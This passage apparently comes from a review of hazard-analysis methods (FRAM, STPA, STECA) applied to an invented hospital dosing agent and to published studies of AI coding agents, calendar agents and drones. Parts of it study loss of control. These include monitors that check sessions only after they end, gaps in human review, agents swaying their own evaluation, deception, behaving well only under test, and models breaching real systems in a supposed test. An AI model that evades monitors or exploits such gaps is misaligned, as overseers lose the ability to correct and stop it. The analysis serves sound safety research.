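In the second step, the analyst describes how each function's output varies. It may vary because of the function itself (a nurse is tired), its surroundings (colleagues expect haste) or the output of an earlier function. As rough defaults, Hollnagel suggests assuming that people vary quickly and widely, organisations vary slowly but widely, and technology hardly varies unless there is reason to think otherwise. The default for technology suits a simple machine better than an AI agent, which may treat two nearly identical patients differently. The analyst can accept it in the invented hospital because the agent there applies the same rule every day, so its output varies only with the results it receives.

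The simplest description of how a function's output varies covers time and precision. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It is precise if the next function can use it as it is, acceptable if the next function has to adjust, and imprecise if someone has to interpret or verify it first.

The full model contains everything that could vary. In the third step, the analyst looks for resonance using an instantiation, which is the model under the conditions of one particular situation. The following instantiation shows the busy day for a patient whose kidneys slowed overnight.

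| Function | What happens | Time | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample blood | Staff take the sample at 08:00 | On time | Precise |
| Report result | The result arrives at 13:00 | Too late | Precise |
| Propose dose | At 12:00 the agent uses the previous day's sample | On time | Imprecise |
| Review | The pharmacist approves the usual dose | On time | Imprecise |
| Give drug | The nurse gives the approved dose | On time | Imprecise |

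Only one output, the result, is late. The agent does not wait for it, so the proposal is on time but imprecise, and everything from noon onwards runs to schedule. A manager who checked whether patients received their doses on time would find nothing wrong.

The effect is so large because of the timetable. On a normal day the result is back at 10:00, and at noon the sample behind it is 4 hours old. The gap before noon damps small delays, since the laboratory could take almost two hours longer without changing the age of the data. But if the result misses noon, even by a minute, the agent has only the previous day's sample, which is 28 hours old. On the busy day the result is 180 minutes late, so it misses noon by an hour.

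Meanwhile the pharmacist's time for each proposal falls from two minutes to 72 seconds. Suppose an adequate check takes 60 seconds and finding the date of the blood sample, which isn't on the screen, takes another 40. The pharmacist can do both in two minutes but not in 72 seconds. For the patient whose kidneys have slowed, there are four possibilities.

| | 2 minutes per proposal | 72 seconds per proposal |
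|---|---|---|
| Sample 4 hours old | The agent proposes a reduced dose | The agent proposes a reduced dose |
| Sample 28 hours old | The agent proposes the usual dose, but the pharmacist has time to find the date | The agent proposes the usual dose, and the pharmacist has no time to find the date |

If only the sample is old, the pharmacist can still catch the mistake, and if only the review is hurried, it does no harm because the proposal is right. The patient is in most danger when both occur, even though no function has failed.

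A fault tree could show this as two conditions joined by AND, and an analyst might then multiply their probabilities. If late results and heavy workloads each occurred independently on one day in 20, they would coincide on one day in 400. But full wards may well cause both, since the laboratory then has 100 samples to test and the pharmacist has 100 proposals to read. In that case they would coincide on one day in 20. A careful fault tree analyst would also look for a common cause, while a FRAM analyst comes across it when asking where the samples and proposals come from.

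### What to monitor and what to damp

The fourth step is to decide how to monitor and manage the variability. Hollnagel's guide omits most of this step. In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) call it significantly underspecified even in the longer 2012 handbook. They worry that users will revert to controlling variability and neglect people's ability to cope with it.

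The most useful thing for the hospital to monitor is the age of the sample behind each proposal. The hospital could also count the results still missing and the patients on the list at 11:30, which would give half an hour's warning on a busy day.

Several changes could damp the variation. A second pharmacist on busy days would raise the time for each proposal to 240/100 = 2.4 minutes. Showing the sample's date on the screen would save the 40-second search, so a full check would fit into 72 seconds. If the laboratory still needed five hours on a busy day, taking blood at 06:30 would bring the results in at 11:30. R-1 delays the proposals by an hour, so in FRAM's terms it turns a problem of precision back into a problem of time.

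Not all variation needs damping. Sorting the proposals frees four minutes for each patient whose dose the agent would change, so an analyst would want to keep this habit but improve how the pharmacist sorts. It would be better to spend the extra time on patients whose kidney function has been changing over the past few days. Sorting by the age of the sample wouldn't help, because on a busy day all 100 samples are equally old.

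### Scoring and simulating variability

FRAM is mostly qualitative because, according to Hollnagel, nobody has found a generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino, 2017) is one of several attempts to do so. It models runway incursions with 24 functions, from the weather radar to a pilot starting to cross a runway. Three experts supplied the weights.

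Each output receives a timing score (1 for on time, 2 for too early, 3 for too late, 4 for not at all) and a precision score (1 for precise, 2 for acceptable, 3 for imprecise, 4 for wrong). The score of a coupling is a product of five numbers:

timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × scenario factor

The timing and precision factors are each 2 if the coupling amplifies variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps variation. The scenario factor describes four conditions on the day: the complexity of the airspace, the state of the air traffic controller, the state of the organisation, and disruptions such as a blackout. Each condition has a level of 1, 2 or 4, which the analyst multiplies by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how strongly the condition affects the function. The scenario factor is the average of the four products, but never less than 1. For communication between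 pilot and controller in the worst scenario, it is (2 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/4 = 2.625.

Because a function doesn't behave the same way every time, a Monte Carlo simulation draws the scores at random from a probability distribution, multiplies them, and repeats this, here 1,000 times. For example, a function that is usually on time scores 1 with a probability of 70%, 2 with 15%, 3 with 10% and 4 with 5%. Patriarca and colleagues set the threshold at 24, the product for an output that is late (3) and acceptable (2), on an amplifying coupling (2), in a scenario that doubles the effect (2). They call a coupling critical if it passes the threshold in more than 5% of runs.

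The score for the coupling from pilot–controller communication to the start of a runway crossing never exceeded 24 in the mildest of six scenarios. It exceeded 24 in 27.5% of runs in the next four scenarios and in 77% in the last, which combines a controller in the worst condition with a major disruption. Patriarca and colleagues concluded that airports should monitor everyday radio traffic, for instance whether staff use standard phrases and full call signs.

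The 77% is the share of simulated runs in which a score based on expert opinions exceeded a threshold the researchers chose, not the probability of a runway incursion. They acknowledge that real data may help validate the method. Some of the published results also do not follow from the published weights. For the coupling from the communication equipment to pilot–controller communication, the formula gives a scenario factor of 1.5 in both the third and fourth scenarios, yet the reported shares are 0.1% and 15.8%. A misprint or an unreported step could explain the difference, but a reader cannot tell which figure to believe.

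Later studies can also reuse such numbers for other purposes. *Quantification of FRAM models using Coloured Petri Nets* (2024), which simulates FRAM with a different kind of diagram, reuses one of the experts' distributions and credits Patriarca's team. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017) applied the Monte Carlo approach to railways, again with distributions based on expert judgement.

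The formula can also miss harm that arises from several couplings together, because it scores each coupling separately and the analyst then looks for chains of critical ones. In the hospital, with the same kind of weights, the late result might score 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the imprecise proposal 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. Even if the busy day doubled both scores to 12, neither would reach a threshold of 24, although together they produce the overdose. The hospital could lower the threshold, but it would do better to simulate real quantities from its own records, such as the hour at which results arrive and the number of proposals.

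Other researchers let the functions influence one another as the simulation runs. Hirose (2020), in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, quantified FRAM because qualitative FRAM analyses are hard to validate. His models derive each function's variability from working conditions, using a technique for estimating human reliability. In one case study, he tracked how the feasibility of the crew's procedures changed during an air crash. In another, he concluded that drivers must stay involved even when an automated car does most of the driving. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau (2021), in *FRAM and STAMP*, list applications in manufacturing, including one that pairs FRAM with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach. Researchers can use these simulations to work out what a set of assumptions implies, but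 not to show that the assumptions are right.

### Getting at real work

Most users of FRAM never run a simulation, and their difficulties begin at earlier stages of the analysis. Sujan and colleagues looked back on five studies that members of their team had carried out in hospitals and dental practices. They describe the problems frankly, though they are assessing their own work.

To model work-as-done, the analyst has to observe the work or hear about it from the people who do it. One of the five studies examined blood sampling in four Scottish hospitals, where the danger is that a tube carries the wrong patient's label. The researchers made 50 sets of observations and held 15 interviews. They found that the work depended heavily on the label printers, and one resulting proposal was to repair the printers promptly. In an English surgical emergency unit, COVID-19 restrictions cut the observations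 short, so the researchers relied mainly on interviews with 31 people and workshops with 14.

What people say about their work in interviews may differ from what they do. Hollnagel advises interviewers to ask about routines rather than successes or failures, for example what signals that a task can begin, or what people do when information is missing. The question about missing information would probably have revealed that the hospital agent routinely used old results, if someone had asked the programmers as well as the pharmacist.

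In a study of patients on blood thinners before heart surgery, researchers interviewed 18 professionals in Australia and the Netherlands, stopping when three interviews in a row had produced no new function. They found that staff kept personal checklists and notebooks to avoid mistakes. Written procedures would not have shown these safeguards, and colleagues often didn't know about them, so they were missing when the person who kept them was away.

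### Large diagrams and the choice of functions

A FRAM model soon becomes hard to read as functions are added. If each of n functions has one output, and that output can connect to any of the five other aspects of every other function, there are 5 × n × (n − 1) possible couplings. The hospital's five functions allow 100. One of the five studies, on why Scottish dentists apply protective fluoride varnish to so few children, had 33 functions, which allow 5,280. Only a small fraction of these exist in practice, and whoever builds the model has to identify them.

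Hollnagel advises starting with four to six main functions and describing the whole activity before going into detail. Researchers studying a neurosurgery unit found that FRAM models can become overwhelming, and they used simulated scores to choose which couplings to discuss with staff. This use of the scores is more modest than predicting risk and easier to defend, because staff can object if a coupling seems unimportant to them.

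Slater considers FRAM underused in practice and proposes a standard reporting tool to help people apply it consistently (*A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*). Longer guidance includes a 476-page book edited by Patriarca (2026). Large language models can speed up the first draft of a FRAM model, but Slater (2025) observed in *The Full Set* that their analyses were fragmented and linear unless experts guided and checked them.

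The choice of functions is a deeper problem. FRAM can only lead an analyst to things that follow from what the analyst has already named, although Hollnagel writes that an analyst can start anywhere because the method ensures that all the necessary functions turn up. If the hospital's analyst calls the laboratory's output "kidney result", that description fits both a result from that morning and one from the day before. Every coupling has a source and a destination, so no red rings appear, and the diagram counts as complete even though the one distinction that matters, the age of the result, is missing from it.

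In the dental study, two researchers independently sorted interview extracts and other material into the model's functions and agreed on 84% of it. They therefore applied one model fairly consistently, but two separate teams might still have built different models. Hollnagel partly accepts this because he holds that there is no single correct level of description.

Sujan and colleagues say that the standard for judging a FRAM model depends on its purpose. In what they call computational FRAM, the model should represent the real system, and a missing function is a defect. In reflexive FRAM, the diagram helps people examine their work together, and differences between models matter less. The discussion can be valuable in itself. The heart surgery teams, for instance, noticed that patients had only their memory to rely on for when to stop their medication, and suggested an automatic text message.

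This reply is fair, but it makes it harder to say what the diagram adds to a well-run conversation. Reflecting on the dental study, Sujan and colleagues concede that interviewing dentists about what got in their way might have led to similar recommendations. Only a controlled comparison could show whether the diagram leads to better ones.

There is also little evidence yet on what happens after a FRAM analysis. In three of the five studies, the researchers had no data on actual improvements. The Scottish hospitals did not fully carry out the seven improvements from the blood sampling study because staff and priorities changed. FRAM has been applied many times, though. *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*, by Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues, reviewed 33 studies in health care alone. The invented hospital could at least compare the ages of its samples at noon before and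 after a change, which would take only weeks.

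## What have these methods found in systems with AI agents?

The hospital's agent applies one fixed rule, so an analyst can predict what it will do with an old blood result. Most AI agents run on models that learned their behaviour from data, and developers look for danger mainly by testing the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, consider such tests necessary but insufficient. In one of their examples, a model for allocating care to high-risk patients used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had worried about bias. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

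Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA to AI systems in 2024 and called the result PHASE. Researchers have since applied system-safety methods to a coding agent, a calendar assistant, a drone and a welfare office. They found many plausible dangers, including several in how organisations oversee AI, but they worked mostly on paper or in simulation. None of these studies measured whether the findings made a system in use safer.

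### A coding agent inside the company that built it

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to one case, a generic developer of advanced AI whose engineers use its models as coding agents that write and run programs. Such an agent may be able to change the company's software and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and evaluate the agent.

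They examined loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues did not estimate how likely this is. There is no agreed way to break the path to loss of control into steps, there is no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They also chose not to use fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, partly because control could be lost gradually, without a clear triggering event.

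The imagined company restricts access to its models and sensitive systems, and automated monitors watch the agents and pass a small share of cases to people. Staff review the agents' code before it enters the shared codebase, at least some agents run in restricted environments, and employees can report worrying behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues took these safeguards mostly from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and added some assumptions of their own. They asked whether serious risks remain despite them.

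### What the published rules leave open

They began with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming developed in a 2015 thesis at MIT. Engineers can use it before a design exists, when they have only a "concept of operations", a document that describes how people intend to run the system. For each command in the document, the analyst records who gives it, what it controls and what feedback comes back. The analyst then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate, and counts anything missing from the document as a finding.

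AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They first used only companies' safety frameworks and reports and the laws in force, and labelled each element as stated, implied or absent. If these sources didn't mention a universal industry practice, they did not count the omission as a gap. They then compared the resulting requirements with research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each requirement met, violated or unknown. Outsiders can't check the unknown requirements until the company discloses the relevant information.

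The resulting model has 15 controllers (five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles) and 21 rows, one for each control relationship. Here are four of the rows as examples, in simplified form.

| Controller | Command | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI monitor | Examine agents' activity and pass on concerns | Agents at work | Record of the agent's session |
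| Human code reviewer | Approve or reject a change | Shared codebase | The change, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
| Executive safety officer | Allow temporary use of a model before a full audit | Decision to deploy | Absent |
| Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model | Decision to deploy | Absent |

The first pass revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published concept. Companies describe their day-to-day controls in some detail, and the open questions about those controls mostly concern quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The documents contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates.

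Four of the 21 rows have no named controller. The documents do not identify who maintains the policy on what a model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who can pause a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders have a reasonable claim to know who does them.

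Companies also don't say who is responsible for the policies behind their automatic controls. For example, they describe a mechanism that lets an agent run certain commands without asking, but not who writes and revises the list of commands. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so if each change adds a small, sensible exception, nobody has the job of noticing how far the agent's permissions have grown in total. Rasmussen's drift could begin this way, and an organisation could address it fairly easily by giving someone that job.

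Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model before its audit, but nobody with the matching power to cut it back. Another row of their own model weakens this finding, because it gives the same safety officer authority to restrict the scope of deployment. A narrower but still important gap remains, since nobody in the published record has the stated task of pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

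Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned all these tasks internally without publishing that it had. They don't report how many requirements they judged met, violated or unknown, so a reader can't tell how much the second pass added. The method's main strength is that outsiders can use it. If the invented hospital published only a statement that "a pharmacist approves every dose", a patients' group could use STECA to ask who decides how old a blood result may be and who can switch the agent off.

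### Commands that arrive too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure. A safety and security team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent changes the codebase. They identified eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output enters the company's systems without effective independent checks.
- Automated systems alone filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
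- The safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond those for which the company has validated it.
- The agent acts faster than staff can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the criteria, tools or data that staff use to evaluate it.
- Technical dependencies prevent staff from safely shutting the agent down or undoing its work.

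Each hazard has three layers of constraint. For the mismatch between safeguards and capabilities, the first is that safeguards must always be adequate for the deployed model. The second is that if they are not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The third is that if losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, and resume only after validating the new safeguards.

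The analysis covers seven commands and lists 22 unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues look most closely at the one in which the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have reached them late. Carlucci and colleagues wrote about 250 such scenarios with a language model's help and grouped them into 35 general types.

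The delay comes partly from how the monitors are designed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitors that examine an agent's session after it ends, and where a company specifies the delay before human review, it is about 30 minutes. A stop command that depends on this feedback comes too late for the session that caused the alarm and can only prevent a repetition. Faster staff would not change this, but safeguards that block individual actions as they happen could, and companies use some of these for their most autonomous agents.

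The STPA has two unacknowledged weaknesses. First, its seven commands do not include approving code for the shared codebase, although the STECA model includes a human reviewer who gives that command. The table therefore has no place for a reviewer who approves a harmful change. Second, the hazard about automated filtering seems to describe the company's normal operation, since an AI filter discards most of the monitor's alerts before anyone sees them. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be a state that designers never want. Therefore, either the assumed design violates a constraint from the first day, which would be a major finding, or the hazard is too broad.

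### How safeguards weaken in ordinary use

For the FRAM analysis, Carlucci and colleagues assumed all the controls exist and work. They modelled four main functions: an engineer develops software with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company integrates the changes, and monitors watch the agent. Two background functions supply the computing infrastructure and the policies.

Most of the variation comes together at integration, where the reviewer has to reach one decision from the engineer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. The score may arrive after the decision. The policies affect all four main functions at once. The researchers used these features to derive four patterns through which control could weaken without anything failing.

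- Correlated drift: staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressures and reduce safety margins together.
- Model swap: the company replaces the model overnight, while the monitors and review rules still suit the old one.
- Codebase saturation: the agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the material that staff and later agents use to judge what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests may gradually acquire it too.
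- Anchored review: the agent's explanation accompanies its code, so the reviewer checks whether the code fits the explanation and is less likely to form an independent view.

Correlated drift matters because when several checks weaken together, the share of harmful changes that gets past all of them can rise much faster than the miss rate of any one check. Suppose a harmful change has to pass three independent checks, and each misses 10% of such changes. Then 0.1³, or one in 1,000, gets through all three. If pressure to work faster doubles each miss rate to 20%, 0.2³, or eight in 1,000, get through. A manager who looks at one check at a time would see its miss rate double but would not see the eightfold increase. Even more harmful changes get through if the checks tend to miss the same ones.

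Anchored review could also happen in the invented hospital. If the agent added a persuasive sentence to each proposal, such as "kidney function stable, usual dose", the pharmacist might look for confirmation in the record. On a busy day the pharmacist would find it, because the newest result there would be a day old. More time would help only if the pharmacist used it to check the sample's date.

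Carlucci and colleagues had to adapt FRAM in two ways. They overrode Hollnagel's default assumption that technology hardly varies, because an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's while the agent works at machine speed. They had also placed policy-making in the background, which FRAM treats as constant, but they moved it to the foreground for correlated drift, because that pattern is mostly a change in policy.

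The more serious limitation is that FRAM is meant for work-as-done, but the researchers had only public descriptions of how companies intend to work. Without operational data, they could not tell whether any company's safeguards are drifting or how strongly explanations influence reviewers. They discarded two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality. Few authors report such failures, and reporting them makes the remaining four patterns a little more credible.

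A company could check the patterns with figures it probably already has. The researchers suggest tracking how much agent activity the monitors cover, the time from alert to intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details could help an attacker. They leave it to companies with such data to rank the dangers.

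They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but they ran the three in parallel, so the order is untested. They also write that analysing the model alone would not have produced their findings, which is true almost by definition because the findings concern the organisation. The study does not address whether an experienced security manager would have produced much the same list.

### Bringing in people outside the organisation

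Analysts who lack operational data can ask people who have experience with the system. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tried this in a Dutch city in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). They studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether citizens qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that programmers derived from the law and does not learn, so it resembles the hospital's agent more than the coding agent. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms.

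The researchers changed the second step of STPA. They drew a first map of the system, mainly from the register, and printed it on large sheets of paper. In two three-hour workshops, they asked six people to correct it, add to it and write questions on it. Two worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. The researchers merged the six maps into one control structure and did the other steps themselves.

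What people added to the map depended on where they worked. City staff added the political bodies above the system. The civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of Avola. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

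The analysis produced four loss scenarios, each involving more of the system than the last. In the first, Avola makes a wrong recommendation from outdated data, a caseworker trusts it, and a citizen loses benefits. In the second, staff handle complaints one at a time, so nobody sees a pattern or asks the developer to correct it. In the third, the ombudsman cannot examine how programmers translated the law because the documents don't describe the tests. In the fourth, citizens' organisations cannot bring a credible court case because there are no figures on errors. The city wrote in its own assessment that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

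Only the first scenario begins with a wrong recommendation. The others concern missing feedback, and they explain how an error could persist for years despite several layers of appeal. Engineers who studied only the software would probably have ended their analysis at the caseworker.

The scenarios are hypothetical, though, and no citizens who had applied for benefits took part. The participants knew about applicants' problems from their work, which is useful but not the same as having applied. De Troya and colleagues write that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards. The register alone is a weak comparison, because an ordinary STPA team would also interview staff and read internal documents, as these researchers did, so it is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed.

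The idea is still worth copying. The invented hospital's control structure has no arrow from the patient to anyone. Drinking very little can reduce kidney function, and a patient who had drunk almost nothing since the previous morning could have told the nurse so hours before the laboratory result arrived. An analyst who invited patients to correct the diagram might well have learned that they could provide this information.

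### Turning findings into limits on an agent

An STPA requirement helps only if something enforces it. Even if a developer instructs an agent not to reveal private information, its language model may misread the situation and reveal it anyway. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to derive limits and enforcing them outside the agent.

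One example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Every tool works correctly, and the harm comes from the order in which the agent uses them and the information it carries from one to the next.

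Doshi and colleagues replaced the opening steps of STPA with a list of the people the agent affects and what each of them values. They turned each value into a loss, looked for behaviour that could cause it, and decided which losses were important enough to address. For example, the user values privacy, so emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees. The other attendees value prompt notice, so the agent must tell attendees about every change.

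They then rewrote each requirement as a rule that a program can check. The first rule restricts the flow of information by barring emails from containing anything that must be kept private from the recipient. The second restricts the order of actions by requiring one email to each attendee directly after every change. A separate program would intercept each use of a tool and either block it, require a further action, allow it, or ask the user.

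The program can apply the rules only if the data are labeled. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that tools must declare what they can do, how confidential their data are and how trustworthy their output is.

They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

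This is a stronger result than a test on a few hundred conversations, but it applies to a simplified model with correct labels. The researchers had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls, tried it with a real agent, or measured how often it would interrupt users. The program would not catch an appointment with the wrong label. Rules can also conflict. For example, one strict policy would block all email after the agent has listed events, but the agent presumably has to look at the calendar to find a clash, so it could never send the notices that the second rule requires. The researchers also suggest a less strict option, which is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes.

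R-1 in the hospital suits this approach well. A program outside the agent could reject any proposed dose unless the blood result carried that day's date. This would have to be the date of the sample, because if it were the date of the laboratory's report, a badly delayed result from older blood would pass the check.

Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow task because it is hard to state precise requirements for one that can do almost anything. Other systems are hard to analyze because their designers can't point to the part that makes a particular decision. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The policy they learn is, in this study, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions to fly a simulated drone through a forest and deliver a package.

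The system had no separate parts for navigation and avoiding trees, so an ordinary control structure would have shown little. The researchers instead divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission but tested it on one phase at a time. To find loss scenarios, they disturbed the conditions and observed what went wrong, rather than tracing causes around a control loop. The last step is to use the results to change the training, then repeat the analysis.

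They reported results for avoiding obstacles at five wind speeds.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The researchers attributed most failures to corrections that were too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and among obstacles like those in training.

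Their own data do not support this conclusion. They had defined coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even when passing a single tree in still air, although every flight reached the other side. They based the conclusion on losses and overlooked the hazard, which is the mistake STPA should prevent. The calm-air test also had only 20 flights. A drone that failed on 14% of flights would still complete all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

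The researchers then added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether this helped. They presented no results for the other two phases or for faulty sensors, and did not fly a real drone. Unlike standard STPA, the method measures how quickly performance deteriorates as conditions get worse. If the hospital's agent had learned its dosing from past cases, analysts could vary the delay in laboratory results in a simulation to find out how long a delay made its proposals dangerous.

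### When the agent may not cooperate

Safety analysts normally assume that the people in a system are generally trying to avoid failure with the information they have. Kroll and colleagues repeat this assumption, and CAST and FRAM both depend on it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an AI agent could violate it by adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring. None of their four patterns requires an agent to intend to avoid monitoring, so their FRAM analysis does not cover that case.

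STPA is less exposed to this problem, because the analyst considers the worst case and can ask what happens if the agent does not obey. But an analyst who finds that a controller has a false picture of the process usually recommends more feedback. If the agent can influence that feedback, more of it may make the controller more confident without making the picture more accurate. The feedback then has to come from a source the agent cannot affect.

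In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) drew up a table of prompts for this kind of analysis. They considered a simple loop in which people control a system that contains AI, and asked how the properties of AI could undermine each part of the loop. Each row traces a hazard to an unsafe control action, then to a cause, and then to a property of AI such as deception or fast change. Analysts use the rows in the fourth step of STPA, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. A second arrangement of the table starts with the properties of AI, for people who write rules about those properties.

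Many of the prompts describe problems that can arise without ill will on the AI's part. Managers may know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily to do so, or they may relax a safeguard because no accident has happened yet. Staff may overestimate what the AI can do, or fail to notice that conditions no longer resemble those in training. Other prompts concern the AI's goals. Training may have produced a goal that looks like the intended one in every test but differs from it in use, or the AI may behave well only when a test is likely.

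One prompt covers the possibility that the AI refuses a command because it understands, better than its controller, that obeying would break a safety constraint. The controller might not be able to tell a justified refusal from a dangerous one. In the hospital, an agent that withheld a dose despite an order to propose one might be protecting the patient or malfunctioning. Designers therefore need to give staff a way to find out why the agent refused, as well as a way to overrule it.

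Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent reads intercepted chats and flags bomb plots. Staff check the agent by reading samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and comparing them with other intelligence. The researchers found the table straightforward to use and many of its rows relevant. They did not compare using the table with doing STPA without it, or have anyone else try it, so its benefit is unknown. Fillingham worked on both this study and the coding-agent study, so the two do not support the approach independently.

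The imagined agency also shows that sampling can provide weak feedback. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations concerned a plot, staff who read 1,000 of them would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any that did (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), so they could easily conclude that the agent was missing nothing.

The table covers systems in operation that have human controllers. Barrett and colleagues left out groups of AI agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and the managers and regulators above the control loop. The table only partly fits the hospital's agent, because the agent chooses doses itself. The prompt about dependence still applies. If pharmacists stop working out doses themselves, managers may find after a few years that they can no longer switch the agent off.

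Safety researchers disagree about how far to take such scenarios. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, because these questions draw attention away from the organisations in which harm arises. Barrett and colleagues include such scenarios but leave open whether their table would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could at least show designers that they should not build it. Analysts studying a particular system can often avoid the dispute by including an uncooperative agent as a worst case without deciding how likely it is, provided that this does not weaken their analysis of ordinary organisational problems.

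An agent with no hidden goal can also do harm if it or the people running it have a false picture of its surroundings. Suppose a company tests how well its models can break into computer systems, and a setup mistake lets them breach real organisations. In STPA's terms, the staff running the test have a false process model, because the environment is not the one they intended.

The models in this supposed case are also controllers, since they choose the actions, and an analyst would have to distinguish two possibilities for each. If a model mistook the real organisations for part of the test, its process model was false too, and clearer information about its surroundings might have stopped it. If it had good evidence that they were real and continued anyway, the problem lay in how it chose its actions, and better information would not have been enough. In both cases, the analyst would also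 ask how soon staff could have learned that a test had reached outside systems, and from what feedback.

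## How well do the methods find hazards, and do analysts agree?

An organisation choosing between these methods needs to know how many of the relevant hazards each method finds, whether repeating an analysis would give the same result, and whether using the method leads to fewer accidents. Each question needs separate evidence, because two analysts might agree on every item in a list that omits the late blood result, and managers might fail to act on an excellent list.

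Most publications on the methods describe what an analysis found. Sadeghi, in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, writes that researchers call validation important but rarely address it explicitly. The few tests of agreement and accuracy have mostly produced mediocre scores.

### Regulators try STPA

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored project in which aviation regulators tried STPA. About 20 specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, ICAO and NASA took part. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

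Before studying the method, some of the participants wrote down the questions they wanted answered. After a short course and some workshops, they applied STPA to real aircraft systems that authorities had already approved on the basis of standard analyses. A separate team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service. The participants saw the records only after finishing their own analyses, and then compared their results with the records and the standard analyses.

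One of the systems was a program that protects an aircraft from an engine stuck at high thrust. If the pilots abandon a takeoff and an engine keeps pushing, the aircraft may run off the runway, so the program shuts the engine down. Shutting it down in flight is an unsafe control action. The program would do this if it determined that the aircraft was on the ground and the engine was stuck. It treats an engine as stuck when the actual thrust reads high but the commanded thrust is low. The participants then had to work out how the program could receive such feedback without any component failing.

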